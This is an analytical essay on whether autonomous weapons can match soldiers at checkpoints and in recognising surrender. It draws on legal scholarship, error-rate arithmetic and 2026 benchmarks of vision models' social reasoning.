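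Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, then asked how AI could protect civilians. They reviewed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify what had led to harm. In one case they describe, a pilot had information about a threat but connected it with the wrong place, and attacked the civilians and friendly troops there. Having a human at the trigger did not prevent the attack, because the mistake came before the decision to fire.

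Judging by the Iraqi figures, Lewis's argument seems to matter just as much at a roadblock, even though a sentry depends less than a pilot on what other people tell her. Chiarelli kept the same young soldiers behind the guns but changed what drivers could see and what gunners knew about those drivers.

Fear distorts the decision to shoot. In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, the Dutch researcher Arne Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues had 36 police officers face suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered. When a small cannon could shoot plastic pellets back at the officers, they shot surrendering suspects more often and their aim got worse. Their eye movements barely changed, so they were apparently looking in the same places but acting more on what they expected to see.

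Practice also makes a difference in the laboratory. Joshua Correll and colleagues reported in 2007 that police officers in a video-game task told armed from unarmed men better than members of the public did, though both groups showed racial bias in the speed of their responses. In 2015 Adam Biggs and colleagues found that training volunteers to hold back a response reduced the number of civilians they shot in a simulation. A plastic pellet is a much milder threat than a car bomb, and experimenters show their subjects far more armed men than a sentry meets in a normal week, which encourages shooting. These studies are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in war.

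### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took up the MHAT-IV findings soon after they appeared and argued that robots would never behave perfectly in war but could come to behave more ethically than human soldiers. Besides having no need to defend itself, he said, a robot would feel no anger and could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. It would also avoid what he called scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already expect. The anxious Dutch officers seem to have done something like this. A robot working beside soldiers might also report their crimes, which is attractive because few soldiers said they would report one another.

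Arkin presented this as a research goal, not a description of existing robots. His argument is strongest for abuse, since a machine that feels no hatred will not kick a prisoner out of hatred. It applies less to the death of the man with cataracts, which did not depend on anyone being angry.

Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer and professor at the University of Copenhagen, makes the fullest version of the case in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well about it, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions, and does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research to show that real people fall short in all of these ways, particularly in danger.

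Heller discusses cognitive and social biases, physical limits, situational constraints, and negative emotions. Several of these biases could affect a sentry at a checkpoint. She might overestimate the chance of a car bomb because she remembers last week's (availability bias), forget how few drivers are bombers (base-rate bias), and take a man's sweating as proof once she suspects him (confirmation bias). Heller doubts that training can remove these biases. Teaching people to reason statistically has had some success with simple tasks, but researchers have seldom tested it in complex and unfamiliar settings.

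He also thinks the law of war demands much less human understanding than critics suppose, and that some of its central tasks, such as identifying combatants, "involve little more than object recognition". He answers the objection that machines cannot feel compassion by saying that the law does not require it, that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good, and that compassion itself sometimes leads to bad results. He does not accept that a weapon "decides" to kill, since it carries out targeting rules that people have chosen. He concludes that, as sensors and AI improve, autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

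Heller says the most persuasive argument against autonomous weapons is that a country's leaders may find it easier to go to war if machines spare its own soldiers, and civilians too. He says critics have understated this argument, but adds that it applies to most of the weapons developed over the past century.

### The reply to Heller

Two years later, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic responded in the same journal, the Harvard National Security Journal. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), they accept that soldiers are flawed and praise Heller for taking them as they are, but dispute nearly all of the argument he builds on that.

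Writers responding to Heller say they know of no critic of autonomous weapons whose case depends on soldiers being mostly good. They argue that people wrote the law of war for other flawed people, and that a machine does not fit into it, however accurate it is. This answers Heller on the principled objections, but it does not show that frightened soldiers actually use the judgement that would be lost by delegating decisions to machines.

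Schwarz and Renic agree that the biases Heller lists make it hard for soldiers to follow the law. But they object that he examines a human being as an engineer would examine a faulty device, and so leaves out what experience teaches people about particular situations. Their objection has some merit, since a list of errors would leave out Scharre's team on the Afghan mountainside. But soldiers' mistakes did kill the drivers, and an account of soldiers' judgement that leaves out such mistakes would be just as incomplete.

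Heller compares autonomous weapons with older practices such as reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone. They quote Heller's admission that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will engage. They argue that choosing a category of targets beforehand differs from deciding whether to attack a particular person at the time.

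The reply is most damaging on how well machines see. Heller's evidence includes a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, and a threat detector with "nearly 95%" certainty. Schwarz and Renic traced the second figure to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. At a roadblock, a detector that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless people would flag 500 of the 10,000 drivers in the earlier example, whereas the imaginary sentry shot ten.

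They describe the belief that machines will eventually outperform humans morally as "an article of faith". They list the trouble computer vision has with bad weather, unusual angles and violent actions that look much like harmless ones. The studies they cite on this date from 2020 to 2024, and computer vision has improved since then, so some of these weaknesses may be gone. They concede that more data and better hardware will probably fix some of the problems, and say it is an open question whether the rest can be fixed. That seems right, but it gives no more reason to expect failure than success.

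Heller objects to comparing real machines with an ideal soldier, but Schwarz and Renic point out in their reply that he is open to the same objection, because he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. They also expect autonomous weapons to make war more violent, and they offer arguments for this but no casualty figures.

### What would a fair comparison be?

An army testing whether an autonomous gun can replace a sentry has to choose which sentry to compare it with. A frightened nineteen-year-old with no laser, shouting in English, would set a low standard. If the army can afford an autonomous gun, it can presumably also afford barriers, lights and training, so it should compare the gun with a soldier who has all of these. There is also a case for using the average soldier, since armies have to staff their checkpoints with the people they have. Whichever it picks, the army should give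 the soldier and the gun the same equipment. Otherwise it may credit the gun with an improvement that came from a better camera, which a soldier could have used too.

Any comparison of soldiers with autonomous weapons has to count both kinds of mistake, shooting harmless people and missing bombers, because a weapon can be programmed to make fewer of one by making more of the other. A gun programmed never to fire, for example, would kill no innocent drivers but would miss every bomber.

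The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted per encounter or per operation. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot and kill someone in 10 of every 1,000 tense encounters, and a machine does so in 5. The machine's error rate is half the soldiers', but machines don't need sleep, and a commander who risks no soldiers by using them may put them in many more places. If they encounter 10,000 people where soldiers would have encountered 1,000, they kill 50 by mistake instead of 10. Heller's worry about leaders going to war more readily is the same problem on a larger scale. The rate per encounter matters most to a lawyer examining a single shooting, but the residents of a city will judge the army by the total number of people killed.

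Good data on how often soldiers get it wrong are scarce. They may become scarcer because the US defence secretary has decided to scale back the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, according to CERL, an ethics and law centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

### A thousand soldiers and a thousand machines

Even an accurate average error rate can mislead, because it doesn't show whether mistakes happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose a thousand soldiers at separate checkpoints each have one doubtful encounter a day and get it wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The army can expect about ten mistakes a day. There will be six on some days and fifteen on others, but more than twenty will be very unusual, and there is effectively no chance that all thousand soldiers will fail on the same day.

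Suppose a thousand identical machines replace the soldiers and make no mistakes on 99 days out of 100. On the hundredth day, something happens that their designers did not foresee. It might be a national holiday, when wedding parties and football fans across the country fire rifles into the air. Every machine detects the same pattern, matches it to the same target profile and opens fire. The machines still average ten mistakes a day, but all thousand mistakes happen on one day.

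Most real cases would fall somewhere between these two. If *n* guards each err with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two guards' errors, the variance of the daily total is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a typical day strays from the average. With a thousand guards and a 1 per cent error rate:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average mistakes a day | Standard deviation |
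|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | about 3 |
| 0.05 | 10 | about 22 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 10 | about 100 |

Even a slight tendency to fail together makes the daily total far less predictable and testing less informative. If the army tests the identical machines for 50 days, it will record 50,000 encounters, with a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. Such a record would look superb, but it would cover only 50 days' conditions. The same trial with soldiers would turn up about 500 mistakes, enough for the army to estimate how often they get it wrong.

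Soldiers' judgements are not fully independent of one another either. Soldiers share rules, rumours and training, and in 2005 many of them relied on signals that Iraqi drivers did not understand. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* found that 45 per cent of the variation in soldiers' combat experience lay between companies, so soldiers in the same company tend to share the experiences associated with misconduct. Even so, a thousand people brought up in different homes will rarely all misread a scene in the same way, and one of them may recognise that it is a wedding.

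One advantage of shared errors is that engineers can correct them in every machine at once. After the first disaster, an update could train every machine overnight to recognise celebratory gunfire, while an army needs months to retrain a thousand soldiers and then has to train their replacements too. But an enemy who learns from the disaster what sight or sound makes one machine fire on a crowd can reproduce it at any checkpoint where the army has not yet installed the update.

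## Can a machine read a person's intent?

A wedding party and a gang of attackers may both be firing rifles, so a machine that recognises every rifle correctly can still misjudge the people holding them. Critics of autonomous weapons think machines can recognise a rifle but can't work out what its owner means to do, which they consider a different task. Their opponents think judging intent is a harder version of the same task, and that machines are gradually learning to do it.

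### From an image to an alarm

A camera records an image as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable settings, turns the grid into a score for each category it covers, such as 0.93 for "rifle" and 0.04 for "broom". Engineers train the network on images that people have labelled. They compare its scores with the labels, adjust the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeat until the network does well on images it was not trained on.

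A score of 0.93 means a 93 per cent chance that the object is a rifle only if engineers have checked that about 93 in every 100 objects with that score are rifles. That check may not hold in another town where rifles are rarer or farmers carry different tools.

Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and the system treats everything that scores above it as a rifle. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer rifles but mistakes more brooms for rifles. Reducing both kinds of mistake takes a better network or better evidence. In an autonomous weapon the threshold is part of the target profile, so whoever sets it also chooses, perhaps without thinking of it this way, how many harmless people the weapon may attack for each attacker it stops.

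Software follows movement by linking the images of one person from frame to frame. This produces a track, a record of the person's position, speed and direction, and perhaps the angles of the limbs. A network can score a track much as it scores a picture, and label it "running" or "raising an arm".

According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), armed forces already have networks that can recognise weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds. These are easy to label for training because a person can point to them in a picture. Intent is harder to label, because nobody can tell whether a film of an approaching car shows a bomber or a distracted father without finding out what happened afterwards. Bombers are also rare, so engineers have few recordings of them. Engineers can film actors instead, but the network may then learn how actors behave rather than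 how bombers do.

The facts that reveal a person's purpose may not appear in the image. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example of missing context in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Like the Harpy, a radar-guided missile will attack a radar even if it stands on top of a school. At a checkpoint, the missing fact might be that the wind knocked down the warning sign an hour ago, or that the driver's wife is in labour. A machine with more sensors and a log of the day's events could account for some of this, while a sentry who has just come on duty may know none of it.

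### What an alarm is worth

Suppose engineers overcome these difficulties and build a good detector of attackers. Suppose also that 2 of every 1,000 people who come to a checkpoint are attackers, and that the detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. All the figures in this example are invented to show how the calculation works.

On average, the detector flags 1.9 of the 2 attackers and about 20 (2 per cent) of the 998 harmless people. So only about 9 per cent of the roughly 22 people it flags are attackers. A gun that fired at everyone the detector flagged would shoot more than ten harmless people for each attacker.

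If 90 per cent of harmless people obey a warning, such as a shout or a bright light, but only 10 per cent of attackers do, then about 2 of the 20 flagged harmless people will ignore it, as will 1.7 of the 1.9 flagged attackers. About 46 per cent of the flagged people who ignore the warning will therefore be attackers.

| | Attackers | Harmless people | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who arrives | 2 | 998 | 0.2% |
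| Flagged | 1.9 | about 20 | about 9% |
| Flagged, and ignored the warning | 1.7 | about 2 | about 46% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (how often attackers produce the evidence ÷ how often harmless people produce it)*

The odds that an arriving person is an attacker start at 2 to 998. An alarm multiplies them by 47.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.02), and an ignored warning multiplies them again by 9 (0.90 ÷ 0.10). An alarm is strong evidence, but the starting odds are very low.

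The same arithmetic applies to a human sentry, as the earlier example of 10,000 cars showed, so she also gains a lot from a few seconds of shouting and waiting. Asking a question may help even more if an attacker cannot easily answer it.

Repeating the same warning may reveal less about a person's intent than it seems to. If people responded to a second shout independently of the first, ignoring both would raise the chance that a flagged person is an attacker to about 89 per cent. But a deaf man who missed the first shout will miss the second too. If half of the harmless people who ignored the first warning obey the second, the chance rises to only about 61 per cent. A sentry, or a machine with a loudspeaker and a lamp, therefore learns more by switching from sound to light than by shouting again.

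Shooting on the alarm alone would require a very accurate detector. If it caught 95 per cent of attackers, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in every 52,000 harmless people for 99 out of 100 flagged people to be attackers.

### "Something a robot could not do"

The arithmetic holds only if a machine can detect attackers. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding their intentions, "something a robot could not do". According to the report, one way to understand a person's intentions is to understand their emotional state, which only a being with emotions can do.

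In its best-known example, a mother runs after her two children near a soldier, yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier could recognise that she is afraid and the children are playing, whereas a robot might register one person running towards it and two armed people.

A robot built in 2012 would very probably have failed with this family. The general argument is weaker, because sharing a feeling is only one way to predict what someone will do. A dog handler can often tell that a dog is about to bite without knowing what it is like to be a dog. The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, whom the report quotes in support, claimed only that a system without emotions could not predict people's emotions or actions *from its own states*. Their claim does not rule out that such a system could learn to predict them by observing a great many people.

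A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva objected that the report had simply asserted what machines cannot do. It raised the questions of how much understanding of intentions the task needs and how much soldiers typically have. The second question anticipates Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier.

By October 2013 Human Rights Watch was more cautious, writing that it would be "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to program a robot with the human qualities needed to assess intentions. Annett and Giordano (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent", a claim about current systems that tests can settle. The two researchers, from the US National Defense University, would give machines more freedom to sort sensor data but require immediate human approval for choosing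 and attacking targets.

### Ramos on the ridgeline

Ray Ramos, a former Ranger leader, thinks waiting for better technology misses the point. Ramos (2026) begins *We Shot the Wrong People* with his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

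Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But a city street in wartime is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and civilians who move unpredictably. A child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers weigh the context and the social cues, while a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned and produces probabilities. He attributes the problem to a lack of judgment rather than a lack of data or computing power.

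His own story is awkward evidence for this, because experienced soldiers with good equipment all pointed him towards the same wrong conclusion. He admits that an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants machines to inform the decision and a person to make it. That is reasonable, but the incident is better evidence for using the machine than for leaving the decision to a person.

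The way a machine works doesn't imply that it will often be wrong. A sentry's belief about a driver is also uncertain, whether or not she puts a number on it. Ramos is more persuasive in arguing that networks do best when new cases resemble the ones in their training, and that a street in wartime keeps producing cases that do not. If that is the difficulty, networks should make errors on unfamiliar scenes, and researchers can count those errors.

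### What the tests of 2026 found

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that machines read people badly for technical reasons, such as poor vision and too little suitable training data, and that these limits are shrinking. Machines already do better than people on some judgements that a sentry has to make. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about where things are in relation to one another after a movement. On questions about relations, such as which of several objects is closest to another, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 per cent of the time and people 87.2 per cent. On whether objects were near something, or how many were, the model scored 85.6 per cent and people 71.3 per cent. People did worst when the movement changed the answer. In those cases, every mistake they made on questions about depth was to give the answer that had been right before anything moved.

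The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide. A machine that tracks distances well would be useful when a car is approaching a barrier, but its measurements would not show why the driver had failed to stop.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that includes inferring purposes from pictures and video. It has 522 questions about photographs and video clips that an attentive adult could answer without expert knowledge, but whose answers nobody could read directly off the image. One clip shows a person running after a bus and then stopping, and the question is why. The social questions cover intentions, beliefs, roles and unspoken rules.

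On the social questions in the test Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), twenty people got 89.1 per cent right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 46.1 per cent, and the average model got 24.4 per cent. Social questions were the hardest of the test's four kinds for 21 of the models, and 23 of the 25 did worse on video than on still images. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), published by Elorian, which helped build the test, gives an example in which several people stand around a parked aircraft. The aircraft's open access panels show that they are crew preparing it, but three leading models took them for visitors on every attempt. A machine that makes this mistake could also misread the intent of armed men at a roadblock.

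These results support Ramos's view that current machines are poor at reading people in ordinary scenes, but not his claim that more data and computing power cannot help. The social scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 14.2 per cent for version 4.8 to 22.4 for version 5 and 34.8 for version 5.5. Those of OpenAI's Sol models fell from 27.3 per cent to 22.4, then rose to 36.4. When Guo and colleagues sorted the models' failures across the whole test, they attributed 53 per cent to perception, such as overlooking a decisive cue, and 41 per cent to wrong inferences about things the image did not show, including people's motives. Better vision might therefore remove about half of the errors, and the rest are closer to what Ramos means by judgement.

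The researchers' choice of questions favours people. They discarded any question on which the reviewers did not all agree, and kept only 522 of the original 3,466. Such disagreements are common at real checkpoints, where two sensible people can watch the same car and judge it differently. So a score of 89 per cent on everyday scenes doesn't mean that a sentry would be right about 89 per cent of drivers. The models wrote an average of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per question, whereas a sentry facing a moving car has only seconds.

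Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, tested whether models can act on what they infer about people. They had vision-language models, which process both images and text, control a simulated household robot and scored its words and actions in 750 short episodes. In one, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for some. The robot has to refuse and also move the cup, because it is within the child's reach.

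The models were generally good at remembering what residents had told them. They did worse when they had to work out what a resident had seen or heard earlier, and the leading models did worst when several people's interests conflicted. Both weaknesses would matter at a checkpoint, where a sentry needs to know whether the driver saw the signal and may, like Krulak's corporal, face gunmen and a crowd at the same time. The household test was also easier than a checkpoint in some respects, because the researchers gave the models a correct history of earlier conversations and labelled the faces they recognised. However, a smaller model improved after the researchers trained it on examples of social interaction, as defenders of the machines would expect.

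### Getting it right every time

A guard makes the same judgement thousands of times, so reliability matters as much as best performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a group. Across all the models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Given four tries, the top five found the right answers in every group of questions, so they were inconsistent more than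 incapable. A machine at a barrier cannot identify which of its four answers is right, although a majority vote would remove some of the errors.

The test exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in May or June 2026. Models have also improved quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant gains over the six months before the launch in November.

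Small inconsistencies can add up when a camera watches someone continuously. Suppose it takes ten images a second for ten seconds, and each image of a harmless driver has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm. If those chances were independent, the driver would have a 9.5 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in the 100 images. Engineers can filter out momentary errors by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for several seconds. Neither this nor a majority vote across the images will help a driver whom the network misclassifies in every image.

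### An enemy who studies the machine

In the checkpoint example, the detector's success rate was fixed at 95 per cent, but attackers will try to lower it. Human Rights Watch quoted the security scholar Armin Krishnan's warning that insurgents could easily trick robots by hiding weapons or exploiting the limits of the robots' sensors and behaviour. Ramos makes a similar point about enemies who deliberately blend into their surroundings.

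Suppose attackers find out which cues raise the score, and the detector then catches only 30 per cent of attackers. In every thousand arrivals, it still flags about 20 harmless people but on average only 0.6 attackers, so attackers make up about 3 per cent of those flagged. The total number of alarms falls only from about 22 to 21, so the army might not notice that the detector was missing most attackers until a bomb went off.

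An enemy can also interfere with what the sensors pick up. Joseph Chapa testified at a hearing in Washington that small changes in a system's input can produce very different outputs (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A printed pattern that means nothing to a person can make some networks mislabel the object it is stuck to. An enemy who wanted a massacre in front of the cameras could try to make harmless people resemble attackers, and the toy guns in Human Rights Watch's example might be enough to do it.

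People fall for tricks as well. If soldiers relax when they see children on the back seat, a bomber can put children there. Scharre's team in Afghanistan mistook a scout's radio for whistling. But a suspicious soldier can ask a question the deceiver has not prepared for, and the soldier at the next checkpoint may notice something different. Machines could in principle ask questions too, and an army might buy machines from several manufacturers so that one trick would not work on all of them.

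It is doubtful that this would work well. Guo and colleagues tested 25 models from eight companies and found that when at least five failed a question, typically about 80 per cent of those that failed did so for the same reason. Nobody had designed those questions to trick machines, so an enemy who looked for weaknesses shared by different companies' models might well find them. Changing the target profile often and keeping it secret would make the search harder.

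### Evidence from combat

None of these tests took place in combat. They used everyday photographs and video, simple puzzles and a simulated home. The existing combat evidence is about recognising objects. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back* summarises a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Operators had programmed the drone to fly towards a petrol station, and its AI system selected the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to reach them and exploded nearby, killing three civilians.

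Ukrainian officials said the drone's code showed which types of object it had been trained to recognise and attack. Nothing in this account suggests that the system tried to judge anyone's intent. The case is good evidence that armies are already willing to let machines choose targets near civilians, but it doesn't show whether a machine can tell a bomber from a lost driver.

The drone carried its own small computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, whereas models such as GPT-6 Astra run in data centres. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another. The same is true of test scores. A system built for checkpoints might succeed even though a general model failed to explain why someone stopped chasing a bus, and a gun with a small computer might lack a data-centre model's skill with distances.

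### What would a convincing test be?

A convincing test would need people whose purposes the testers already know. At a mock checkpoint, testers could secretly assign a few role players to be attackers and give others innocent reasons to behave oddly, such as deafness or a quarrel in the car. Soldiers and the machine would judge the same arrivals with the same cameras, lights and barriers, at dusk and in the rain, in a town the engineers had not used to train the machine. Testers should keep the doubtful cases that Guo and colleagues left out, and count missed attackers as well as false alarms. A team playing the enemy should then study the machine for some weeks before the testers repeat the trial.

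Tests with role players could not show how rare false alarms are, because there would never be enough role players. An army could measure this by letting the machine watch real checkpoints, without controlling a weapon, and recording whom it would have flagged. Nearly everyone who passes is harmless, so nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

If no error occurs in *n* independent cases, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the machine wrongly flags fewer than one harmless person in 52,000, a trial would need about 156,000 harmless people and no false alarms. With 1,000 arrivals a day at each checkpoint, that takes about five months at one checkpoint or 16 days at ten. The shorter trial would give weaker evidence, because it might miss every public holiday and most kinds of weather, and identical machines tend to fail together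 when conditions change.

According to Oliverio, Chapa recommended asking how a system fails in the environment where people will use it, and whether they can audit it. The recordings would help answer both questions, because investigators could check the images behind each false alarm for common features.

A machine that only watches cannot issue warnings, however, so this trial would not show how drivers respond to them. In the checkpoint example, the response to one warning raised the share of attackers among the people under suspicion from 9 to 46 per cent. Testers would have to measure drivers' responses at the mock checkpoint, with drivers who have never heard the machine's loudspeaker and do not know what it will tell them to do.

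## Can a robot accept a surrender?

A soldier who surrenders signals his intention deliberately, unlike a driver approaching a checkpoint, who may not know that a sentry is trying to read his. Once the soldier has made the signal clearly, the law forbids the enemy to attack him. Because the signal is deliberate, surrender might be one of the easier intentions for a machine to recognise. It probably is when a man stands in the open with both hands up, but many surrenders are less clear.

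### What the law protects

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*. According to the ICRC, a combatant is *hors de combat* if the enemy has him in its power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or unable to defend himself. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. In *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) add that killing or wounding someone who has surrendered is a war crime, and that commanders may not order that there be no survivors.

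The ban on attacking people who are *hors de combat* covers those whom the attacker recognises as such and those whom he should recognise in the circumstances, so failing to look is no excuse. This wording assumes that someone is there to recognise them. When an autonomous weapon attacks, the person who activated it may be miles away and not watching.

No treaty lists the signals that count as surrender. The ICRC mentions raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, and allows any other suitable way of showing that a soldier has stopped fighting. Jasutis and colleagues argue that the person surrendering is responsible for making it clear. They cite Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent in the Hungarian uprising of 1956, who had a pistol hidden in his coat when he met a group of officers. He quarrelled with one of them and drew the pistol, and they shot him. The European Court of Human Rights was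 not convinced that he had laid down his arms.

Soldiers can misread even a familiar signal. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed them. The incident is still disputed, but apparently one group of Argentines wanted to give up and another did not, and the men who fired may not have known about the flag. A white flag traditionally means only that its bearers want to talk. A surrender works when both sides attach the same meaning to the signal and know whom it covers, and at Goose Green experienced soldiers seem to have got this wrong.

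Lawyers also disagree about whether protection depends on the enemy's ability to take prisoners. The US military's law-of-war manual protects a person who offers to surrender only if it is feasible for the other side to accept. Jasutis and colleagues object that Article 41 contains no such condition. On the American reading, an army might argue that nobody can surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners, so the machine need not recognise the attempt. That would let an army reduce its enemies' protection by choosing a less capable weapon, which is a good reason to prefer Jasutis and colleagues' reading.

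### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave what he believed was the first thorough treatment of the problem. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines can tell military targets from civilian ones. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, since people can, but he claims this would remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

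Part of the difficulty is perception. Finding a soldier in a scene is easier than seeing that he has dropped his weapon, left cover and raised his hands, especially through smoke or in poor light. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a heat source the size of a body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm, but a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet would also fit that profile.

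Context is even harder for a machine to handle, because signals of surrender differ between countries and between kinds of unit, so it has to recognise the intention behind them. Sparrow argues that a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be at fault. If he is sincere, giving the signal immediately changes his status, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise.

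Another problem is perfidy, the abuse of the law's protection to gain an advantage over the enemy. If a machine treated every raised hand as a surrender, soldiers could put their hands up when it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. The machine could easily detect that men who had appeared to surrender were shooting at it again, but if they raised their hands a second time, it would have to judge whether they meant it.

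Sparrow offers three standards for how well a machine must handle surrender: the actual record of soldiers in the field, the performance of a soldier who makes every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Someone who values the laws of war because they reduce suffering should accept the first, but someone who thinks a surrendered soldier has a right to his life will require at least the second. Sparrow does not choose between them. The first standard may be quite low, since frightened police officers in the Dutch experiment shot more of the surrendering suspects.

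### Four ways round the problem

Sparrow considers four remedies that would spare the machine from having to recognise surrender, or make it easier.

An army could require a person to approve the weapon's attacks, but the requirement would have to cover every attack, because the weapon cannot flag a surrender it has failed to detect. The weapon would then lose the ability to fight without a radio link and to act faster than people can think, which are two of the main reasons for building it.

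An army could instead restrict what the weapon attacks or what it fires. A weapon that attacked only other robots would have little military use. If it attacked only units that were shooting, the enemy would stop shooting whenever it came near, which is legal. Aiming at weapons instead of people, or using rubber bullets, would still kill some of those who had surrendered, though fewer.

Soldiers could carry radio beacons that broadcast an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow can imagine this on ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but not on every infantryman, let alone every insurgent. Beacons would remove the need to read gestures only if gestures no longer counted as surrender, and then a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to the machine.

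His preferred remedy is to use such weapons only where surrender is easy to see or rarely arises. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, which a machine could plausibly recognise. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. There is no widely accepted way to surrender in combat between aircraft. This remedy is sensible, but it rules out using the weapons in most encounters where a soldier meets another person at close range.

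### How long is the leash?

Some weapons may not need to recognise surrender. Sparrow compares them to a torpedo, which can run for up to forty minutes before it hits. If the enemy ship surrenders in the meantime, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked a particular target beforehand. Sparrow says an autonomous weapon used this way is on a tight leash. On a long leash, it might roam a wide area for weeks and attack ships that nobody had singled out.

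Suppose a weapon may strike any one of 50 enemy positions, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of holding soldiers who have surrendered but have not yet been collected. If the weapon picks a position at random and cannot recognise surrender, it has a 1 per cent chance of hitting people who have surrendered. The chance that at least one of the 50 has surrendered is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Sparrow thinks that if the machine is a weapon, it is most natural to say that whoever launches it attacks everything it might hit. On that view, the operator has about a 40 per cent chance of having attacked people who had surrendered, however good the machine is at sparing them.

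It seems odd to say that someone attacked people whom his weapon recognised and left alone. Still, the example explains why a low error rate may not satisfy people who think an attacker owes something to each person he puts at risk. Sparrow ends undecided about the long leash.

### From sentry guns to current cameras

Engineers had claimed some success with the simplest signal, raised arms, years before Sparrow wrote. Press reports said the SGR-A1, a sentry gun Samsung's defence arm developed in the 2000s for South Korea's border with the North, could recognise raised arms as surrender. The border strip is about the most favourable place for such a gun, because nobody is supposed to be there. Recognising raised arms would still be a long way from recognising surrender, since it would not help the gun interpret a cardboard sign or a shout, or detect a faked surrender.

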